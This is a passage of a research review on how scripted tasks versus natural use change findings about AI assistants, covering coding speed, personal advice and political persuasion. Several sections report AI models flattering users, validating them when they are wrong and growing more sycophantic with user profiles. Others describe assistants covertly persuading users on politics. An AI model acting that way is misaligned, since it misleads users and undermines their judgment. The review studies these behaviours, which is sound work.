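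Chang and colleagues defend the ban on pasting by arguing that people with a real question usually have it in their heads, not on a screen. That is reasonable for many questions, but a student with a homework problem or a programmer with an error message does have text to paste. For them, the 85% that GPT-4o scored on the full text may be a better estimate than the 75% its users scored.

Requiring everyone to consult the AI may also have affected the results. On moral scenarios, people averaged 79% alone and 72% to 74% with Llama. The drop isn't statistically significant, but if it is real, some of it may come from people who were confident in their answers and would not normally have asked a chatbot.

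The researchers paid participants a flat $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer, to make them care about the answers. They had run separate pilots with 100 people without the bonus and 60 with it. Accuracy was about three points higher with the bonus, and conversations were slightly longer. The comparison is rough because the pilots were separate, and ten cents may be a poor substitute for real interest in the answer. The researchers warn that people might behave differently if the questions were their own.

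### An expectation: a caring or manipulative chatbot

Researchers can change a conversation by how they describe the AI, even without telling participants what to do. In a 2023 experiment, Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for up to about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. According to Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot*, they told one group that the chatbot was an ordinary text-completion program without motives, another that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell a service. Half of each group talked to GPT-3, and half to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

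MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88% of participants told that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. Participants told that it was caring also rated its mental health advice more highly.

People who believed the chatbot was caring also wrote more positively, and its replies became more positive in turn. When people thought it was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative. These differences grew as the conversation went on. Scientific American reports that this feedback appeared with GPT-3 but not with ELIZA, which is consistent with GPT-3 picking up the user's tone. But each combination of description and chatbot had only about 52 people, so the study could have missed a weaker effect with ELIZA.

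The evidence about tone is also weaker than random assignment would normally make it, because the reports mostly group results by what people believed rather than what they were told. More than half of the people told that the chatbot was manipulative didn't believe it, and some may have decided only after seeing how it behaved. Someone whose conversation went badly for another reason would be more likely to believe the warning. The higher ratings in the positive group don't have this problem, because they come from comparing the groups as assigned.

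### Later tests of expectations

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects in a much larger experiment, reported in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. During the chat, participants saw either no label or one of three banners: a statement that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or that warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

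The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, the two warnings moved people's answers from those of the group without a label.

| Outcome | Warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
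| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Intention to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. The results on repairing the conflict support this fairly well, but the results on people's confidence that they were in the right are less clear. Before the study, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, and the 95% intervals for the two warnings extend to −0.19 and −0.20. The warnings could therefore have reduced this confidence about as much as they reduced trust.

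Participants' beliefs about the AI also had less influence on its replies in this experiment than in the one with GPT-3. A suspicious participant might have written more guardedly, but GPT-4o was instructed to take the user's side whatever they wrote. A warning might have a larger effect with an assistant that could change its position.

In other recent studies, researchers borrow the idea of a placebo from medicine and promise people AI help that doesn't exist. In an earlier experiment, described in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026), researchers told some people that a system for solving word puzzles would adapt to them. It didn't, but those people expected to perform better. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) made similar false promises about an ordinary computer mouse. They told 28 students that machine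 learning would steady and speed up the cursor in one condition, and that a sensor reading their body signals would help in another.

Before starting, students rated how well they expected to do compared with the other conditions, from 1 to 7. The average was 3.6 for the plain mouse and about 5.6 for each of the supposed AI versions. Their speed, accuracy and ratings of how demanding the task was hardly differed between conditions, though in interviews many still described the predictive version as smoother or faster. A sample of 28 could easily miss small effects, and a mouse can't adjust to its user's mood as a chatbot can. Earlier placebo studies reviewed in the paper also had mixed results, with some reporting better experiences or faster reactions and others no change.

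*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) used a design better suited to chatbots. Each of 162 participants saw a page giving a model's name and its scores for reasoning, creativity and speed, then worked on three tasks with a model that might be better or worse than the one described. The researchers paired each of three described levels with each of three real levels, in two model families, with nine people per combination. This let them compare the effects of the description and the model. They concluded that people's evaluations reflected expectations more than performance. With 54 people at each described level, a difference between two levels is uncertain by nearly 0.4 standard deviations, so the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

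Descriptions can also affect what people think an AI is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) used videos to present language models as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion presentation affected which mental capacities people attributed to them. A recruitment notice that calls a chatbot a "companion" may therefore influence a study's results before participants start using the chatbot.

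### Guessing what the researcher wants

People who have just read that a chatbot is caring may rate it as caring because they experienced it that way, or because they think the researchers want them to. A change in participants' behavior caused by their guess at what the researcher wants is called a demand effect. The psychologist Martin Orne made the problem well known in 1962. He had people do page after page of additions and tear up each finished page, and they kept going for hours, apparently because they assumed that a scientific experiment must have some purpose.

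Studies of AI often give participants many clues about what the researchers expect. The *ChatBench* instructions included the words "we expect you to use the AI chatbot", which some participants may have taken as a hint to accept its answers. Participants who are warned that a chatbot harms relationships could guess that the researchers expect them to trust it less. But in the 2023 experiment, most people who were told that the chatbot was manipulative said they didn't believe it, which is some evidence that they weren't simply going along with what they thought the researchers expected.

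The strongest evidence that demand effects are usually small comes from political science. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to respond as expected had no consistent effect. It seems participants often can't produce a desired result even when they know what it is, because each person sees only one version and doesn't know how the others are answering.

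*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites this work along with a framework that explains why knowing the hypothesis may not be enough to change how participants respond. They must also want to help confirm it and know how. When a survey asks how much they trust a chatbot, the way to help is obvious, because they can pick a higher number. But participants who learn that researchers expect the chatbot to make them more dependent may have no idea what to type.

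Researchers can also measure how much experimenter demand could affect their own results. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tell some participants that they expect people to do more of something, and others that they expect people to do less. If these signals are at least as strong as any hint already in the study, the average behavior without any hint should lie between the two groups' averages.

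To check a comparison of two chatbots, researchers send both signals to users of each. Let H and L be the averages of people who hear that the researchers expect high or low ratings. Then

lowest effect = L(friendly) − H(plain)

highest effect = H(friendly) − L(plain)

Suppose that people rate their trust in a friendly chatbot at 5.2 after the "high" signal and 4.9 after the "low" one, and their trust in a plain chatbot at 4.6 and 4.4. The effect of friendliness is between 0.3 points (4.9 − 4.6) and 0.8 points (5.2 − 4.4), so demand couldn't explain the whole difference even if it worked entirely in favor of the friendly chatbot.

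De Quidt and colleagues told participants in 11 standard tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, that the researchers expected them to do either more or less. Average behavior differed by only about 0.13 standard deviations between the two groups, although openly asking people to do more or less as a favor had a much larger effect. This suggests that demand, the pressure to do what researchers seem to want, rarely explains a large effect. But Ibrahim's warnings reduced trust by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, so demand could account for a good part of that reduction.

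### Demand effects in a conversation

Participants who want to please the researcher can influence the assistant's replies in a chat study, whereas in a survey they can change only their own answers. If participants guess that a study is about flattery, for example, some may boast to see whether the assistant praises them. The assistant will then appear to flatter people more often than it would when nobody is testing it, and weighting the conversations by topic won't correct this.

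A simple model shows how a small change could grow. Suppose that an expectation makes a participant's messages warmer by an amount e. The assistant's reply returns a fraction b of the warmth in each message, and the participant's next message picks up a fraction a of the warmth in the reply. After several turns, the participant's messages will be warmer by

e / (1 − ab)

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.6, the final change is about 1.4 times the original change, e. A survey doesn't respond to the participant, so b is zero and the change stays at e. The growing differences in tone with GPT-3 and the lack of feedback with ELIZA are both consistent with this model.

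Participants in a chat may also be less likely than those in a survey to act as they think the researcher wants. They would have to keep up the act over many messages, and someone describing a real quarrel may soon forget about the researcher. Mummolo and Peterson's results give some support for this, since their participants struggled to produce the desired result even when answering a few fixed questions.

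No chat study appears to have told some participants that the researchers hoped for one result and others that they hoped for the opposite, and then measured both the assistant's replies and the participants' ratings. The 2023 experiment comes closest, but it varied what people heard about the chatbot, not about the researchers' hopes.

Researchers could test this in an ordinary chat study by telling some participants that the chatbot is caring, telling others that it is manipulative, and giving a third group neither description. They could also show the finished conversations to new participants, again describing the chatbot as caring to some and manipulative to others. If these readers rate the same conversation differently, the description has changed their judgment. If readers who have heard nothing about the chatbot prefer the conversations of people who expected it to be caring, the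 expectation has changed the conversations.

Researchers can make their hypothesis harder to guess by giving participants a description of the study that is true but broader than the hypothesis. *Can Humans Detect AI?*, for example, recruited volunteers for a study of "how people use AI writing tools". Even with a broad description, participants who talk to a chatbot and then answer six questions about loneliness will probably work out what the study is about.

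## Set tasks and real ones in coding, personal advice and persuasion

Researchers have studied AI assistants in coding, personal advice and political persuasion, using both set tasks and people's own tasks. Besides who chose the task, these studies usually differ in year, model, participants and outcome measure, any of which can change a result as much as a script can.

### One set program and developers' own projects

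Early evidence that AI speeds up programming came from a single set task. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked software developers to write a web server (a program that sends web pages to browsers) as quickly as possible. Developers with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, finished 55.8% faster than those without it.

This task probably suited the tool. Public code includes many web servers for a model to learn from, and developers writing a new program didn't have to fit their code into an existing project. Speed was also the only goal in the instructions. The company experiment *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) notes that time on task is one of the most common measures of developers' productivity. But *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends also looking at defects, maintainability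 and security, which a study that times developers on one program can easily miss. It reports that Cui and colleagues found gains in field studies too, but stressed that these depended strongly on context.

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result when it let developers bring their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) covered 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether to allow AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

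| | Peng and colleagues | Becker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One web server | 246 tasks that developers chose |
| Code | A new program | Mature projects they knew well |
| Tool | GitHub Copilot | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet |
| What the researchers randomized | Which people had AI | Which tasks allowed AI |
| Result with AI | 55.8% faster | 19% longer |

The developers' familiarity with their projects may explain much of the reversal. Someone who has maintained a program for five years can often make a change quickly, and knows enough to spot faults in the AI's suggestions. *AI-driven Software Development* reports that the researchers attributed the slowdown partly to reviewing and correcting suggestions. Tool quality is unlikely to explain the reversal, since the later tools were presumably better. A set task in a familiar project might have shown a slowdown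 too, so these two studies can't show how much of the difference comes from who chose the task.

### Tasks that developers kept back

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that carry out longer tasks by themselves. METR (2026) reports on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
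|---|---|---|
| All 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates suggest that AI now saves time, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks developers are probably faster with AI than they were in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster. The main reason for doubt is that more developers than before refused to take part, because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Those who took part submitted each task before learning whether they could use AI for it, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

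A few such tasks could change the result a lot. Let w be the share of a developer's work that goes into withheld tasks, measured by how long everything would take without AI. Then

time saved overall = (1 − w) · saving on submitted tasks + w · saving on withheld tasks

Suppose that AI saves 4% on submitted tasks and, as this developer expected, 90% on withheld ones, and that w is 10%. The overall saving is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 90%, or about 13%, more than three times the saving on submitted tasks. But the 90% is one developer's guess, and the developers in the first trial guessed badly. METR can therefore say that its estimate is probably too low, but it can't say by how much.

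Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandoned long tasks, the no-AI tasks they finished would be unusually short, and the study would underestimate AI's benefit. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI, though METR thinks the main reason for their reluctance was their higher expectations of AI.

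The first trial had the same problem to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes keeping tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended new projects because they were harder to define, although AI might have helped more with them. This is only one account, but it suggests the 19% slowdown may not apply to all of the developers' work.

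*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much the missing tasks and developers could affect the measured speedup, which was about 6% overall in METR's data. Adjusting for both kinds of selection raised it to about 20%, but the author deliberately used assumptions that favor a large speedup and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

Asking developers how much AI helps them avoids the selection problem but depends on their judgment. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. March 2025 fell within the first trial, in which AI slowed developers down. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the survey asked about value rather than speed and covered different people, but METR sees reasons to think the survey answers are too high.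 Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

METR is considering a return to set tasks, which developers couldn't withhold, but the result would then apply only to the tasks the researchers picked. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but even more people might then refuse to join. Letting developers choose their tasks made the experiments more like their usual work, but for many of them working without AI is no longer normal. Some also say that they now take on different kinds of work because of AI, and that they do something else while an agent runs, which makes their time on a task hard to record.

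### Written conflicts and people's own

Research on personal advice includes a closer comparison, because one team used both set tasks and real ones. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI tells people they were right in a conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four written conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read one reply, which either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum.

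In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much the sycophantic AI changed people's answers on seven-point scales, compared with the AI that found fault.

| Format | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
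|---|---|---|---|
| Written conflict, first experiment | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Written conflict, second experiment | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Each effect had the same direction in both formats, and all six estimates were statistically significant. In the live chats, the effect on people's belief that they were right was between half and two thirds as large as with written conflicts. The effect on their willingness to repair the relationship was less than half as large.

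The percentages in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues help explain the difference. It reports that the sycophantic AI raised participants' belief that they were right by 2.04 points (62%) in the first experiment and by 1.04 points (25%) in the live chats. These figures imply the following averages.

| Average belief in being right | AI found fault | AI took their side |
|---|---|---|
| Written conflict, first experiment | 3.3 | 5.3 |
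| Own conflict, live chat | 4.2 | 5.2 |

People whose AI took their side ended up about equally sure of themselves in both formats. Almost all of the difference between the formats came from people whose AI found fault with them. People presumably find it easier to accept that a stranger on Reddit behaved badly than that they did themselves.

The conflicts also differed. To join the live experiment, people had to have had a conflict "very similar" to one of four examples, and the researchers screened out 881 of 1,713 recruits at this stage. The researchers chose ambiguous, fairly minor examples, partly to limit distress, so some participants in the live chats may have been in the right. In the written conflicts, the forum had clearly condemned the people involved. Live participants also had eight turns in which to argue back, while participants with written conflicts read a single reply.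 The two written experiments differed from each other by about half a point on belief in being right, as much as the second differed from the live chats.

Ratings of the AI depended less on the format. In the preprint, the sycophantic AI raised people's ratings of its replies by 9% and their willingness to use it again by 13%, both with written conflicts and in live chats. The written conflicts therefore predicted people's opinions of the AI fairly well, but exaggerated its effect on their opinions of themselves.

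All three experiments compared an AI that took the user's side with one that took the opposite side, so some of the effect may have come from the critical AI rather than the sycophantic one. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results don't conflict.

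Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study in which 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with an AI every other day or were in a group without one. People with the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral AI (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent about as much time with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Nearly half of the people assigned to the sycophantic AI in the three-week study might therefore have chosen a different one.

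### Advice from a model that knows the user

Even when participants discuss their own conflicts, the AI usually has no other information about them. In the three-week study, the researchers reset the AI's memory after every conversation, whereas many commercial assistants keep a record of earlier conversations or a summary of information about the user.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether past conversations with a user make models more sycophantic. They had 38 American college students use a study chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an AI, and the students sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten questions about personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't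 suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

Each model answered without background, then with a student's full conversation history, and then with a short profile that a model had written from that history. The last two columns of the table show the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without background | With full history | With profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
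| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

Gemini was the least sycophantic of the five models without background on the user. With a user profile, its sycophancy rate rose to about 75%, the second highest, and GPT-5.1 became the least sycophantic. A company that tested the models only without background could therefore choose one of the most sycophantic for users whose assistant remembers them.

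Personal information explains only part of the increase. Long, unrelated conversations generated by another AI raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama and 9 points for Gemini, more than half the increase from the students' real histories. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the history itself. The result for Llama is less certain because the researchers left out the 38% of real histories that led the model to produce nonsense.

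Only the background in this experiment came from natural use. The students never asked the ten questions, and the researchers rewrote the conflicts to be plausible for any student. They also limited replies to 75 words, which left little room for sympathy before criticism. Someone asking about a real quarrel might already have mentioned it in earlier conversations, which could have made the model more likely to take their side.

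Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate how closely the models' explanations of political issues matched their own views. The match improved only when a model could infer those views from the student's history, which it often couldn't do. GPT-4.1 Mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4's for 45%. In many tests of political sycophancy, the prompt instead states the politics of an invented user. Such tests may exaggerate how often models echo the views of real users, who may never have mentioned politics.

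### Conversations that someone has to start

Most persuasion experiments have people talk with an AI that argues for a particular position. Outside a study, people first have to start a conversation in which the AI can make that argument.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model. Those who talked to the most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted almost 12 points more than a control group. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

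Participants could leave after two turns without losing any pay, but stayed for seven on average. This suggests that people will keep talking about politics with an AI once they have started, but not that they would start such a conversation themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also assigned the conversations, using a web application to randomly match each participant with a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Experiments like this can show which persuader is more effective in a conversation, but not how many people either would reach.

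*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have focused too much on the effect per person. The effect on the public also depends on how many people have the conversation, as it does with an optional AI listener.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated how many people a chatbot would reach and how much it would persuade them. In an experiment on immigration, a conversation with a chatbot raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points after five weeks. The researchers then advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people $1 to talk to it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If the lasting effect on them was also 5 points, the average effect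 on everyone who saw the advertisement was about 0.04 points.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on how they adjusted for the artificial setting. They assumed that an advertisement has only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, but that a chatbot keeps all of it. The 1% was the lowest estimate from 12 experts they asked about advertisements, and the median was 14%. With the median, video advertisements would cost about $7 per voter persuaded. If chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530. Nobody has measured how much of their effect chatbots keep in real life, but Chen and colleagues noticed that people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than paid survey participants did.

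### Eight weeks of persuasion in everyday conversations

A later field experiment measured persuasion in participants' own conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned them to three groups for another eight. In one group, the assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them ended with a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

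The eight weeks of subtle persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have amounted to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

After five weeks of subtle arguments, only a third of the group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60% by the end. The assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

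To adjust for this, Velez and colleagues used the same calculation as in an encouragement design. The instruction raised the share of people who met an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.068 standard deviations after rounding. If the assistant had made its case to everyone, the effect would only have about doubled. That would have closed roughly a tenth of the gap with the open conversation, which would still have been more than five times as effective.

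Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how the AI argued. A typical conversation with subtle persuasion had only 54 words in sentences that mentioned basic income, while the AI wrote 212 words in a typical open conversation. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation straight away, while the subtle arguments could have been weeks old when their effect was measured. Among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income within a day of the final survey, the effect adjusted for exposure was 0.14. This comparison is less reliable because people who talk about money the day before a survey may differ from those who don't. People may also have guessed from the open conversation what the researchers wanted, although demand effects are rarely as large as 0.36.

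In a smaller experiment on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss an assigned topic, social media. The assistant either presented it in a subtly favorable way or gave a balanced view.

| Kind of persuasion | Who chose the topic | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle, basic income | Participants | 0.034 |
| Subtle, basic income, adjusted for exposure | Participants | 0.068 |
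| Subtle, social media | Researchers | 0.168 |
| Open, basic income | Researchers | 0.36 |

The social media result suggests that assigning a topic can make even subtle persuasion considerably more effective, because the whole conversation is then about that topic. But people may also hold weaker views about social media than about basic income.

The choice of participants also matters. Before the field experiment, Velez and colleagues tested open persuasion about basic income on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. One conversation moved participants' views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters. An experiment on Prolific may therefore overstate persuasion both because it assigns the conversation and because it recruits people who are easier to persuade.

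The eight weeks weren't fully natural either. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive information. The payments and suggested topics probably led to more conversations about the economy than usual. On the other hand, a company could give its assistant less restrained instructions, though at some risk. Even the subtle version made people slightly more likely to see the assistant as biased and less willing to keep using it, and ordinary users, unlike the participants, aren't paid to stay.

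An AI has a better opportunity to persuade people who raise politics themselves, but few people do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that people wanted information rather than recommendations, and sought more of it near elections. Velez and colleagues expect those who raise politics to be the most engaged and therefore the hardest to persuade. That is plausible for committed partisans, but an undecided voter who asks about a ballot measure the night before an election may be unusually open to an answer.

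### Direction, size and reversals

| Finding | Set task or assigned conversation | Closer to natural use | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like a sycophantic AI's replies more | 9% higher ratings | 9% higher ratings | Little |
| Sycophantic AI makes people surer they were right | +1.55 to +2.07 points | +1.03 points | Smaller, same direction |
| AI changes political views | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.034 standard deviations | Much smaller, same direction |
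| AI speeds up developers | 55.8% faster | 19% longer in early 2025, then 4% to 18% less time | Reversed, then uncertain |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro is the least sycophantic of five models | 30%, the lowest | About 75%, the second highest | Ranking reversed |

The persuasion result is the best evidence that the format can change the size of an effect, because Velez and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups from the same sample on the same issue, although the assigned conversation was also longer and more openly persuasive. The change in Gemini's ranking is also fairly good evidence, since the models and questions stayed the same and only the background changed.

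The coding reversal is the most dramatic change but the weakest evidence about scripts, because the developers, tools and code all differed between the studies. An experiment could have the same developers use the same tools on both a program chosen by the researchers and tasks from their own projects. If AI helped only with the researchers' program, differences in developers or tools couldn't explain the result. Adding tasks that the researchers set within the developers' own projects would show whether the difference came from who chose the task or from how well the developers knew the code.
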